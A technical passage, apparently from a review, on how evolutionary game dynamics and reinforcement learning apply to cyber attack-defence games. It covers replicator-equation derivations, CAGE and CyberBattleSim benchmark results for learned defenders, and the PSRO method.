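This is η times the growth rate in the replicator equation. The factor x appears because the agent can reinforce defending only when it defends, and the factor 1 − x appears because a probability close to 1 has little room to rise.

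The same algebra works for any number of actions. If action a has probability p_a and average reward f_a, the expected change in p_a is

p_a · ηf_a(1 − p_a) − (sum over other actions b of p_b · ηf_b · p_a)

= ηp_a(f_a − p_a·f_a − sum over other actions b of p_b·f_b)

= ηp_a(f_a − average reward)

The rule only works with payoffs from 0 to 1, so in the numerical game the defender adds 10 to each payoff and divides the result by 10. This slows the dynamics but doesn't otherwise change them.

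| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Do not defend | 0 | 1 |

Suppose x = 0.5 and η = 0.1. In a round with an attack, x rises by 0.03 if the agent defends and stays the same if it doesn't, an average change of +0.015. In a quiet round, x rises by 0.04 if the agent defends and falls by 0.05 if it doesn't, an average change of −0.005. The agent therefore reinforces defending even when the defence was unnecessary, and it learns only because it reinforces the better action more.

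*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the current form of the result. As the step size shrinks and time is rescaled to match, the learner's path converges to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite period. Many small steps average out chance the way a large population does.

Over longer periods, a Cross learner can behave differently from what the replicator equation predicts. As *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes, the learner's policy stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1, and a policy close to either value may never move away from it. With η = 0.1, a defender whose probability of defending is x = 0.99 has at least an 84% chance of never leaving the server open again, whatever the attacker does, because each round of defending raises x further. Under the replicator equation, x would fall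 again once attacks became rare.

### Q-learning adds an entropy term

Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, stores an estimate Q of each action's value instead of a probability. In a game with one state, the agent updates an action's estimate after each reward from that action, moving it a fraction η of the way towards the reward. It then chooses its next action with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is the exploration temperature. A high T makes all actions almost equally likely, while a T close to zero makes the agent almost always pick the action with the highest estimate.

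With two actions, the log-odds of defending, ln(x/(1 − x)), equal (Q_D − Q_N)/T. If the agent updates both estimates every round, the gap Q_D − Q_N moves towards the true gap f_D − f_N at rate η. The log-odds therefore change at the rate

(η/T)[f_D − f_N − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

Counting T/η rounds as one unit of time removes the factor in front and gives

x′ = x(1 − x)[f_D − f_N − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

The first part is the replicator equation. The second pulls x towards one half, and its pull on the log-odds strengthens as x approaches 0 or 1. Karl Tuyls and colleagues derived the general version in 2003:

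p_a′ = p_a(f_a − average reward) − T·p_a(ln p_a − average of ln p)

The second term comes from entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) compares the first term to selection and the second to mutation. Forgetting has the same effect as exploration, so *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* obtains the plain replicator equations when the learners have perfect memory.

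The derivation assumed that both estimates change every round, but ordinary Q-learning updates only the action taken, so its estimates for rare actions go out of date. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning corrects this by dividing the step size by the action's probability. With a step size of η = 0.01 and an action probability of 0.001, the adjusted step would be 10, which overshoots the new reward by nine times the original error. A designer therefore has to cap the step, which makes the match inexact for very rare actions.

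*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* therefore treats the equation as exact for the adjusted algorithm and approximate for the ordinary one. The approximation can be poor. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) found large discrepancies between the ordinary algorithm and earlier models of it. They also found that cooperation between learners can look stable for a long time and then break down.

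### Exploration in the numerical game

Let both sides of the numerical game explore with T = 0.5:

x′ = x(1 − x)[8y − 2 − 0.5 ln(x/(1 − x))]

y′ = y(1 − y)[4 − 4.8x − 0.5 ln(y/(1 − y))]

Both brackets are zero at x = 0.885, y = 0.378. The eigenvalues there are −0.5 ± 0.96i, so nearby trajectories spiral inward instead of cycling endlessly as they do under the plain replicator equation. Each lap shrinks a small deviation by about 96%.

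The price of this stability is more attacks. The share of attackers who attack rises from 25% to 38%, and the defender's average payoff falls from −2.5 to −2.87. Higher temperatures calm the contest faster and cost the defender more:

| T | x | y | Defender's average payoff | Deviation left after one lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.250 | −2.50 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.869 | 0.297 | −2.64 | 27% |
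| 0.5 | 0.885 | 0.378 | −2.87 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.856 | 0.473 | −3.20 | 0.3% |

The shares and payoff in the row for T = 0 are averages over a cycle. The row for T = 0.2 shows the same rest point that two agents using multiplicative weights reached earlier when they gradually forgot old payoffs.

Most of the extra attacks come from the defender's exploration. Exploration pulls x towards one half, so x can stay near 88% only if defending has a noticeably higher payoff than not defending, which requires more than a quarter of attackers to attack. If only the defender explored at T = 0.5, the attack share would be 35%. If only the attacker explored, the attack share would stay at 25%, the defence share would rise to 95%, and the shares would still spiral inwards. A defender facing attackers who explore a lot could therefore keep its temperature low without losing stability, as long as it has another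 way to keep its estimates current.

The rest points are quantal response equilibria, in which each player chooses better actions more often but still makes mistakes. In *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023) proved that enough exploration leads to a single such equilibrium in any game. For N players, a temperature T above δ(N − 1) is enough, where δ is the most that one opponent's switch can change the reward for any action. In the numerical game as written, δ is 10, so the theorem applies only at temperatures above 10, where both sides would choose almost at random.

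That threshold is far higher than necessary for this game because, as Hussain and colleagues note, zero-sum games, including rescaled ones like this, converge at any positive temperature. They also show that learners who never settle can earn more in total than they would at equilibrium, as happens here. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) studied randomly drawn games in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* and found that learners need more exploration as their interests become less directly opposed. Stability depended on how many neighbours each agent had, not on the total number of agents.

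Other learning rules can converge without moving the rest point. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a "win or learn fast" rule, which takes large steps when the agent is doing worse than a reference policy and small ones when it is doing better. It converges in Matching Pennies, where a fixed step size produces a cycle. Because its updates stop only when the two actions have equal payoffs, attacks would stay at 25% at its rest point in the numerical game. The reference policy can be a Nash equilibrium, but a defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can't calculate one and would need a different reference. A variant called the weighted policy learner also converges in Matching Pennies and needs no reference policy.

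### Policy gradients and rare actions

Many modern reinforcement learning algorithms adjust their policy directly. A softmax policy gives each action a score z and chooses that action with probability proportional to e^z. Policy gradient methods change the scores in whatever direction raises the expected reward fastest.

Raising z_a by a small amount raises p_a by p_a(1 − p_a) times that amount and lowers every other p_b by p_a·p_b times that amount. The expected reward therefore changes by

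p_a(1 − p_a)f_a − (sum over other actions b of p_a·p_b·f_b) = p_a(f_a − average reward)

Under the replicator equation, the score of action a would change at a rate of f_a − average reward. The policy gradient multiplies this rate by p_a, the probability of choosing the action, so the scores of rare actions hardly change. With two actions, if the agent defends with probability x, the log-odds of defending change 2x(1 − x) times as fast as under the replicator equation. At x = 0.01, they change about 50 times more slowly, and under constant attack the agent takes about 12 times as long to go from x = 0.01 to x = 0.5.

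In a game with two actions, policy gradient's slowness partly cancels out, because it also stops an action from becoming rare. After 100 quiet rounds with a step size of 0.1, a policy gradient agent that started at x = 0.5 has fallen only to about 0.03, while multiplicative weights would have fallen to two in a billion. Both then need about 35 rounds with attacks to return to 0.5.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared softmax policy gradient with multiplicative weights in Matching Pennies, against an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The regret of softmax policy gradient grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always loses, the regret of policy gradient grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Multiplicative weights had nearly constant regret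 in both versions.

The useless action hurts the learner after the opponent switches. At that point the learner plays heads almost every time, so its average reward is close to the reward for heads, and the score for heads barely falls. The score for tails barely rises because the learner now rarely plays tails. The useless action's score also hardly changes, so the useless action regains probability as the score for heads slowly falls. A defensive agent with dozens of possible responses, most of them useless at any given moment, could face the same problem.

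Neural replicator dynamics, or NeuRD, removes the extra factor p_a by changing one line of the algorithm. In a neural network that outputs scores, the ordinary method calculates how each weight affects the probabilities. NeuRD instead calculates how each weight affects the scores, and pushes each score by f_a − average reward. With one state and a separate score for every action, this is exactly multiplicative weights. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also recovers the replicator equation, by using the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy instead of the parameters. Without one of these corrections, softmax policy gradient behaves differently from multiplicative weights, although *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists the two as counterparts.

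The correction adds noise when the agent sees only the reward for the action it took. To estimate the update for every action, the agent has to divide by the probability of the one it chose, as Exp3 does. In the ordinary policy gradient, this division cancels the factor p_a. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) points out that nothing cancels it in NeuRD, so when the agent chooses an action with a probability of 0.01, the division multiplies the update by 100. The paper's compromise limits the division, which makes the updates less noisy but slightly wrong on average.

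### Small steps and averaged noise

The link to the replicator equation depends on steps small enough for chance to average out. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated Cross learners with a step size of 0.001, and their paths followed the replicator equation closely. In the numerical game, with both sides' payoffs divided by 10, such learners would need about 63,000 rounds, or seven years at one round an hour, to complete one lap around the rest point. Larger steps are faster but bring back the problems of discrete learning, such as the outward spiral of multiplicative weights.

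A learner can also reduce noise by collecting several rounds of experience before each update. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) simulates learners that update after every five rounds, and their path is visibly noisy, whereas the replicator equation predicts a smooth curve. Larger batches reduce the noise but delay the agent's reaction to a new attack.

### Networks with many states

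A real network has many states, and an action changes which state comes next. Isolating a machine may disrupt work now but prevent a worse breach later, so the payoff from an action depends on what both sides will do in later states.

Bloembergen and colleagues describe state-coupled replicator dynamics, which use a separate replicator equation for each action of each agent in each state. The payoff in each equation is a long-run average reward, calculated as if the policies in all other states stayed fixed. The dynamics multiply each equation by the fraction of time the system spends in that state, so policies change slowly in rare states, which for a defender may include the most serious breaches.

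The model requires the system to keep returning to every state, which excludes permanent damage such as the loss of data without a backup. The number of equations also grows quickly with the size of the network. If each of 20 machines can be clean or compromised, the network has about a million states, and modelling one attacker and one defender with two actions each takes more than four million equations.

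Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, extend the link to actor-critic learning, in which a critic estimates the long-run value of each action and an actor adjusts the policy. The critic learns much faster than the actor, so its estimates are nearly correct for the current policies. The log-odds z between two actions in a state then follow

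z′ = (difference in long-run value) − T·z

This is the Q-learning equation from above, with long-run values in place of immediate payoffs. Geng and colleagues prove that, without exploration, a rest point cannot be asymptotically stable if every agent mixes all its actions in every state. This extends the result for attack-defence games with one state. Exploration at temperature T lowers the real part of every eigenvalue by T, so a mixed rest point is stable exactly when T exceeds the fastest rate at which small deviations would grow without exploration. In the numerical game that rate is zero, so any positive temperature was enough for stability.

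With several states, the rate can be positive. Geng and colleagues simulated a version of Matching Pennies in which one player's choices switch the game between two states with opposite payoffs. When the players considered only immediate rewards, their policies followed closed loops. When they weighted each step's reward at 95% of the previous step's, the policies became chaotic, and tiny differences in the starting point led to very different paths. Exploration at T = 0.1 removed the chaos, and all ten sampled paths converged to equal probabilities.

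Making the critic learn much faster than the actor requires many interactions. In the simulations without exploration, the critic's step size was 0.01 and the actor's was one ten-millionth, so one unit of the policy's time took ten million interactions. A defensive agent could collect that many in a simulator, but it could hardly do so on a live network, where the attacker's behaviour might also change in the meantime.

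### Hidden information and neural networks

Geng and colleagues also assume that every agent sees the current state, but a defender has to infer it from alerts. De La Fuente, Noguer i Alonso and Casadellà (2024), in *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the best action can then depend on the whole history of observations and actions. If a sensor either raises an alert or stays silent at each step, about a million different sequences of observations are possible after 20 steps.

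Hennes and colleagues handle hidden information by running a separate NeuRD update for each information state, a group of histories that the player can't tell apart. The update weights each value by the probability that chance and the other players' choices lead to that state. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies then converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of information states. The guarantee requires that players never forget what they have observed, and it doesn't cover games where the attacker and defender both lose from the same outage, because those games aren't zero-sum.

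The proof also assumes that the agent's probabilities are stored in a table, where it can change each one separately. In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so learning to restore a mail server may change what the agent does about a compromised laptop. Hennes and colleagues therefore tested networks in experiments with two small poker games and a bidding card game. They reversed the rewards at regular intervals and ran each method from 40 random starting points. In all three games, NeuRD came closer to equilibrium than softmax policy gradient, and did so faster. The largest game had 2,124 information states, far fewer than the million alert histories above.

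Since storing an average of many neural networks is difficult, the experiments relied on an entropy term to make the current policy converge. A developer who leaves that term out could easily miss a cycle. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, in which two learners can circle the equilibrium forever while each one's average reward stays at zero, so the training curve is as flat as if they had converged. The paper recommends measuring exploitability instead, which is how much an opponent could gain by switching to a best response. In the numerical game, an attacker gets 1.6 per attack against a defender that has drifted to x = 0.5, even if the defender's average payoff over the whole cycle is still −2.5.

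## Evolutionary and reinforcement-learning defenders on the same tasks

Most reinforcement-learning defenders are neural networks that learn in a simulator, where an attack unfolds over many steps and the defender sees only part of it. Many train in CybORG, the simulator used in the CAGE challenges, so a CybORG agent is a good example of the method.

### Defence as a sequence of decisions

In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) trained a defender in a modified version of CAGE Challenge 2. The network's 16 machines are divided into user computers, enterprise servers and an operational section that the attacker wants to disrupt. The attacker scans a machine, exploits a weakness, gains full control and moves on to another machine. The defender can inspect a machine, remove malware, set up a decoy service or restore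 the machine from a clean copy. Removing malware works only before the attacker gains full control, while restoring always works but interrupts service.

Most actions need a target, so the agent has 178 actions to choose from. Every extra machine adds 11, and a network of 61 machines has 673. In the standard scoring, the defender's reward at each step is

−0.1 × (user machines the attacker controls − 1) − (servers the attacker controls) − 1 if the defender restores a machine − 10 if the attacker disrupts operations

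The formula subtracts one user machine because the attacker starts with a foothold that the defender can't remove. Restoring a server makes up for the penalty of the action after one step, while restoring a user machine takes ten steps, unless the attacker would have used that machine to reach a server. The value of an action therefore depends on what would have happened next, which a payoff table for a single encounter doesn't include.

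The defender has to make this judgement from alerts. In theory, it could keep a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state of the network, and update it at each step:

new belief in state s ∝ (chance of the latest alert in s) × (sum over earlier states r of belief in r × chance of moving from r to s)

This is the same kind of calculation that raised the probability of an attack from 2% to 37.9% after one alert in an earlier example. But Le and Stadler (2025) estimate in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* that CAGE Challenge 2 has around 10³⁹ states, far too many to list. Mujtaba and colleagues' agent feeds its current observation directly into a neural network instead of calculating a belief.

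The agent learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. A second network, the critic, predicts future rewards. Training repeats four steps:

1. Play a batch of simulated attacks with the current policy and record the observations, actions and rewards.
2. Compare the rewards that followed each action with the critic's prediction. The difference is the action's advantage.
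3. Make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, up to a limit.
4. Discard the batch and collect a new one with the updated policy.

The advantage plays the same role as "payoff minus average payoff" in the replicator equation. With the limit that Le and Stadler use, once an action's probability has risen from 10% to 12%, training on the same batch no longer pushes it higher. This prevents a few lucky attacks from ruining a working policy.

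Mujtaba and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 steps, or 2,500 games of 200 steps. Their agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so damage 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

### Results on CAGE Challenge 2

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 16 entries to the original challenge, which has 13 machines and 145 defensive actions. Every entry faced the same scripted attackers. B-line has a map of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has no map and takes over every machine in one section before moving to the next. A third attacker does nothing, which tests whether a defender can recognise that there is no threat.

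Hierarchical agents did best overall. A hierarchical agent contains several policies, each trained against one attacker, and a selector that identifies the attacker and picks the matching policy. The top entry, CARDIFF, combined this design with PPO.

Le and Stadler later beat CARDIFF's overall results with BF-PPO, a method that approximates the belief with a set of guesses about the network's state. To update the set, the program picks an old guess at random and simulates one step from it, using the action the defender took. If the simulated alerts match the real ones, the program keeps the resulting state as a new guess. Once it has enough guesses, it gives one to a PPO network as if it were the true state.

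These are average scores over 100 steps, where 0 is perfect:

| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| One of the single PPO agents | −17.2 | −22.9 |
| Best ensemble of PPO agents | −11.4 | −19.4 |
| CARDIFF | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| BF-PPO (2025) | −12.8 | −11.6 |

BF-PPO cuts CARDIFF's losses against Meander by 30%. Against B-line its advantage is small, and the best ensemble from the original competition still scores better.

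BF-PPO also had an easier task. Le and Stadler trained a separate defender for each attacker, so no defender had to work out which attacker it faced. BF-PPO's guesses come from running the simulator, which contains the attacker's script. A defender on a real network would need an accurate model of both the network and an unknown intruder, and its guesses could be badly wrong if the intruder behaved differently from the model.

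### What CAGE Challenge 4 scores measure

CAGE Challenge 4 replaces the single defender with a team and lasts 500 steps. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran the two defenders that other researchers use as baselines. KEEP uses a graph neural network, and H-MARL Expert is hierarchical. KEEP scored −191 and H-MARL Expert scored −131, both close to their published scores.

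Rice and colleagues then changed the attacker's behaviour without giving it any new actions. After scanning a machine, the attacker now exploited it with a probability of 80%, up from 50% or 75% depending on whether it had already searched that part of the network. The attacker also escalated faster and returned more often to machines it already controlled. Rice and colleagues chose these probabilities by hand and did not search for the defenders' weak points.

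| Defender | Standard attacker | Changed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |

The defenders' losses rose about sixfold against the new attacker. Any defender would lose somewhat more, because the new attacker is more aggressive. Retraining both defenders against it would show how much of the increase comes from their having learned to beat the old one. The ranking of the two defenders stayed the same, which is some reassurance for people who use the benchmark to choose between methods.

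The gap between the two is harder to interpret. About 40 of the 51 points that separate them against the standard attacker come from the one-point penalty for restoring a machine. The simulator also applies this penalty when it discards a restore order because the agent is still busy with its previous action, so a defender can lose points for orders that had no effect on the network.

Scores also vary by chance. Two identical copies of KEEP can differ by up to 15 points on the same 100 simulated attacks because the policy chooses its actions at random. Training adds far more variation. When Rice and colleagues repaired faults in the released training program and retrained KEEP from three random starting points, the average scores ranged from −317 to −190, a spread about two and a half times the gap between the two reference defenders.

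These scores can't be compared with the perfect score of 0 that some randomly generated teams reached in the coevolution study of CAGE Challenge 4 described earlier. Those contests lasted only 75 steps, so the attacker had much less time.

The usual scores count compromised machines only at the end of each step, so they miss any machine that an attacker takes over and the defender restores within the same step. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, therefore also counted compromised machines in the middle of each step. They trained PPO agents with several reward formulas on networks of 2 to 50 machines, with 25 training runs for every setting.

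Defenders lost the fewest machines on average when the reward was +1 if the attacker controlled no machines and −1 if it controlled all of them. More complex rewards, with separate penalties for different actions, did worse and made training less stable. A reward that penalised the defender only when the attacker controlled every machine did worst, so a simpler reward wasn't always better. When two learning methods use different rewards, a difference in their results may come from the rewards rather than the methods.

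### Training against changing attackers

A defender that trains against one fixed attacker learns a best response to it, which can perform badly if the attacker changes behaviour. Suppose the attacker in the numerical game attacks in 20% of rounds. Never defending then loses an average of 2.0 per round and always defending loses 2.4, so a good reinforcement learner stops defending. If the attacker switches to constant attack, this defender loses 10 per round until it learns again. A defender that kept defending in 5/6 of rounds, the equilibrium share, would lose an average of 2.33 per round before the switch and 5 after it.

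*PoolFlip* (2025) introduces a simulated security game for several learning agents. It criticises earlier experiments for letting a learner face one fixed opponent for a long time. An intrusion detection system has to block a new variant of known malware the first time it appears, so a fairer test would use opponents that the defender has never faced, possibly from a known family.

Potteiger and colleagues (2026) trained defenders for this problem in an extended version of CAGE Challenge 2. Besides the stealthy exploit described earlier, attackers can flood a machine with traffic, for instance to create a diversion. Nobody knew how best to use these actions, so the researchers first trained attackers against existing defenders and then retrained the defenders against the trained attackers.

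The usual reward gave attackers too little guidance, because a diversion may help only many steps later. Potteiger and colleagues therefore rewarded attackers for progressing through the stages of an attack, which made them more successful. The retrained defenders did significantly better against these attackers and still coped with the original scripted ones. But this was one round of adaptation, and an attacker trained against the new defenders might find another weakness.

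In self-play, both sides learn from repeated contests. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, used it to train defenders and also proved that the best strategies in their game have a threshold form, in which the defender acts once the probability of an intrusion passes a certain level. This reduces the search to finding a few thresholds and gives operators a rule they can check. The proof depends on the game's structure, in which the main decision is when to act. A defender with 145 possible actions may have no such simple rule.

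### Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning in one simulator

Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity* (2023). They trained attackers and defenders together in CyberBattleSim, a network simulator first released by Microsoft, and then played every trained attacker against every trained defender. All the policies were neural networks, and each method trained for 24 hours on the same type of four-core processor.

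The reinforcement learner was advantage actor-critic, or A2C, a policy gradient method with a critic but without PPO's limit on updates. The evolutionary algorithms worked directly on the networks' weights:

- The cross-entropy method samples several networks, ranks them by their results and moves the average towards the best.
- The fitness-based evolution strategy tries one random variation at a time and, if it wins, moves part of the way towards it.
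- The (1+1) evolution strategy also tries one variation, but moves all the way to it if it wins.

Two hybrids alternated A2C with one of the evolutionary methods. The results show the attacker's reward averaged over all opponents, including untrained ones, so lower is better for a defender and higher is better for an attacker.

| Training method | Reward the defender allowed | Reward the attacker earned |
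|---|---|---|
| A2C + fitness-based strategy | 189 | 345 |
| Fitness-based strategy | 205 | 323 |
| Cross-entropy method | 216 | 293 |
| A2C + cross-entropy method | 233 | 340 |
| No training, random actions | 279 | 38 |
| A2C | 296 | 349 |
| (1+1) evolution strategy | 300 | 98 |
| No defender | 325 | – |

A2C trained the best attacker, but its defender did worse than one that acted at random. The hybrid of A2C and the fitness-based strategy had the best defender, both on average and against every individual attacker. Shashkov and colleagues suggest that A2C struggled as a defender because the attacker kept learning, which made the defender's environment less stable.

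The ranking is weak evidence, however, because Shashkov and colleagues trained only one network with each method. The 100 contests per pairing measure how good those particular networks are, but not whether another training run would produce similar ones. KEEP's retraining results show how much training runs can vary. Shashkov and colleagues also say it is premature to draw conclusions about statistical significance.

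The results don't support a general preference for evolution either. The gap between the best and worst purely evolutionary defenders, 95 points, is slightly larger than the gap between the best of them and A2C. The (1+1) strategy came last in CyberBattleSim, yet it trained the strongest Connect 4 player when players couldn't search ahead. In a simpler security game with three devices, its defender tied for second, losing 23 of 100 contests on average, while the cross-entropy defender came first, losing 17.

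The defender's task in CyberBattleSim also leaves out much of what makes network defence difficult. The defender's 13 inputs are the time, how often it has reimaged each of six machines, and whether each machine is running. Its only actions are to reimage one of the machines, which takes that machine offline for 15 steps, or to do nothing. It receives no alerts, so it can learn a good timetable for reimaging but not how to respond to signs of an intrusion. The attacker sees what it has discovered and can choose from 1,542 actions. The experiment therefore can't show whether evolutionary methods would still do well if the defender had to interpret alerts.

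In the MIT graduate thesis *Analyzing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Coevolution in Cybersecurity Simulations*, Turner (2022) studied a similar question using networks generated from data on real software and vulnerabilities. Turner treated the evolved population as a single mixed strategy, with each member's share as the probability of playing it, which makes the defender unpredictable even though each member's policy is fixed.

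Turner found that coevolution coped better than multi-agent reinforcement learning with badly chosen hyperparameters, the settings that a designer fixes before training, such as step size. This helps when nobody knows the right settings in advance, but it doesn't mean that coevolution performs better when both methods are well tuned. Turner suggests using coevolution as a benchmark for tuning reinforcement learners when there is no other way to tell how close they are to the best strategy. The thesis isn't fully independent of the CyberBattleSim study, because Erik Hemberg and Una-May O'Reilly supervised the thesis and co-wrote the study.

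### A learning defender against an equilibrium strategy

Both studies test evolutionary algorithms rather than evolutionary game models. Other studies compare reinforcement learning with strategies derived from game models.

*Network Defense Decision-Making Method Based on Stochastic Game and Improved WoLF-PHC* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2019) models attack and defence as a stochastic game, in which each side's actions move the network from one state to another. It uses a graph of possible attacks and defences to keep the number of states manageable. The defender learns online, during the contest, and doesn't assume that the attacker is fully rational.

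The learning rule, WoLF-PHC, combines Q-learning with the "win or learn fast" principle. The defender estimates the value of each action in each state and shifts probability towards the action with the highest estimate. It decides whether to take a large or a small step by comparing its current policy with the average of its past policies, so it doesn't need to know the attacker's payoffs.

Suppose the defender values defending at −4 and not defending at −10. If it currently defends 30% of the time and has averaged 50%, its current policy is worth −8.2 and its average policy −7. It is losing because its current policy is worth less than its average one, so it takes a large step towards defending.

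Yang, Zhang and Zhang added eligibility traces, which spread each reward over the recent states and actions that led to it. In basic Q-learning, the effect of a breach at the end of a five-stage attack spreads back through the estimates one stage at a time, over repeated attacks. With traces, a single breach can change the estimates for all five stages, so the defender learns faster.

One study reported that the learned strategy beat the Nash equilibrium strategy against attackers with bounded rationality. Another study from 2019 compared nearly the same learner, also with eligibility traces, with an evolutionary-equilibrium strategy. Both comparisons favour the learner by design, because it can adapt to its attacker while the equilibrium strategy stays fixed.

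The numerical game shows how large this advantage can be. Against an attacker who attacks every time, a learner that settles on always defending loses 4 per round, while the equilibrium mixture loses 5. Against one who never attacks, the learner eventually loses nothing, while the mixture loses 1.67 per round. They do equally well only if the attacker attacks exactly a quarter of the time.

However, multiplicative weights, an evolutionary rule, would also learn to defend against the constant attacker and to stop defending against the absent one. These results therefore show the value of learning during the contest, whether the rule comes from evolutionary methods or reinforcement learning. A fair comparison would give WoLF-PHC and multiplicative weights the same information and run them against the same attackers, including some that learn. None of the studies described here made this comparison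 in a cyber-defence simulator.

An adaptive attacker could also reverse the result. An opponent who understands a learning rule can stay quiet until the defence weakens, as the patient attacker did in the numerical game. An opponent can't manipulate a fixed equilibrium strategy this way, but that strategy does worse than a learning defender against a predictable attacker.

### Operational use

Simpler forms of automatic response are already common. Rice and colleagues note that companies use playbooks that isolate or reimage a machine without human involvement when a known signature appears. But as of November 2026, they knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Military and intelligence agencies might use one secretly, but there is no public evidence of that. The evolutionary defenders described in earlier sections also ran only in simulations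 or on test systems.

The position was much the same in 2023, when CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in a joint report with the Alan Turing Institute that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber-defence system operationally. CSET's researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 23 experts from government, industry and academia. They concluded that such a system must keep records that people can audit, let operators redirect or stop it, and work on networks that don't exactly match its training environment.

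That last requirement is a particular problem for neural networks with a fixed set of inputs and actions. Shashkov and colleagues say that their agents would be ineffective on a computer network with a different layout. Potteiger and colleagues cite earlier work in which merely reordering the machines in a defender's input made the defender perform much worse. Newer graph-based designs reduce this problem because they learn from the connections between machines instead of their positions in a list.

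Mujtaba and colleagues redirect an agent without changing its trained policy, by mixing that policy with another that favours the operator's current priority, such as keeping data confidential. If the trained policy restores a database server with probability 0.1, the other restores it with probability 0.7, and the operator weights them equally, the agent restores it with probability 0.4. This method worked on networks of 16 to 61 machines, whereas building the priorities into the training reward failed on the larger ones. But all these tests were in CybORG, and an operator would still need to know what the agent gives up when priorities change.

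### Comparing the methods

Published results often describe a single successful agent, which makes it easy to underestimate the computation required. Le and Stadler's training runs took 4 million steps each, and they needed four runs per attacker to measure the variation. Bates and colleagues used about 1,478 processor days in total, including preliminary experiments. Multiplicative weights needs only one running total per action, but it requires much more computation if every combination of actions across a network counts as a separate strategy.

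In the table, "evolutionary game rule" means a rule such as multiplicative weights running inside one agent.

| | Evolutionary game rule | Evolutionary algorithm | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Payoffs of all actions, or estimates from the action taken | A simulator, opponents and a score for each contest | Observations and rewards, usually from a simulator with an attacker |
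| Handling of state | Basic versions ignore it; extensions need separate probabilities for each state | Depends on how the designer represents the policy | Central to the method, but hidden states require memory or a belief |
| Adaptation to a changing opponent | Continues during use, but may cycle or react slowly after a quiet period | Usually happens in training, through coevolution | Possible during use, but large neural networks usually need retraining |
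| Computing cost | Very low for a short list of actions | High, because every candidate needs many contests | High, with up to millions of steps and several training runs |
| Guarantees | Limits on regret; average strategies approach equilibrium in zero-sum games under suitable conditions | Few in practice | Some for small problems; none of finding the best policy with a large neural network |
| Ease of explanation | High: past payoffs determine each probability | High for short programs and behaviour trees, low for neural networks | Low for neural networks, higher for threshold rules |

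## Combining learned policies with population dynamics

Reinforcement learning can produce a policy for a network with a huge number of states, but training against a single attacker yields a best response only to that attacker. Evolutionary game theory can find a mix of strategies, but only from a given list. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) combines the two in policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that uses reinforcement learning to produce the policies and game theory to set the mix.

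### One round of PSRO

PSRO holds a pool of defender policies and a pool of attacker policies. It repeats these steps:

1. Simulate every defender against every attacker and enter the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the table for a mixture over each pool.
3. Train a new defender against the attackers' mixture, and a new attacker against the defenders' mixture.
4. Add both to the pools.

The loop stops when neither new policy beats the mixture it trained against. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response. If the oracle is exact and the mixture is a Nash equilibrium, PSRO becomes the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2003.

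Researchers call the table an empirical game because its payoffs come from simulation. Michael Wellman described such analysis in 2006. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2009 Schvartzman and Wellman were using reinforcement learning to train best responses to an equilibrium. The survey also describes parallel work in coevolution, where researchers stored past opponents as an equilibrium mixture to prevent forgetting.

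Suppose each side starts with two policies, and whatever the defender loses, the attacker gains. These invented figures are the defender's average losses:

| | Mail attacker | Web attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mail guard | 2 | 8 |
| Web guard | 6 | 4 |

At the equilibrium, the defender uses the mail guard a quarter of the time and the web guard the rest of the time. The attacker uses each of its policies half the time. The defender loses 5 on average.

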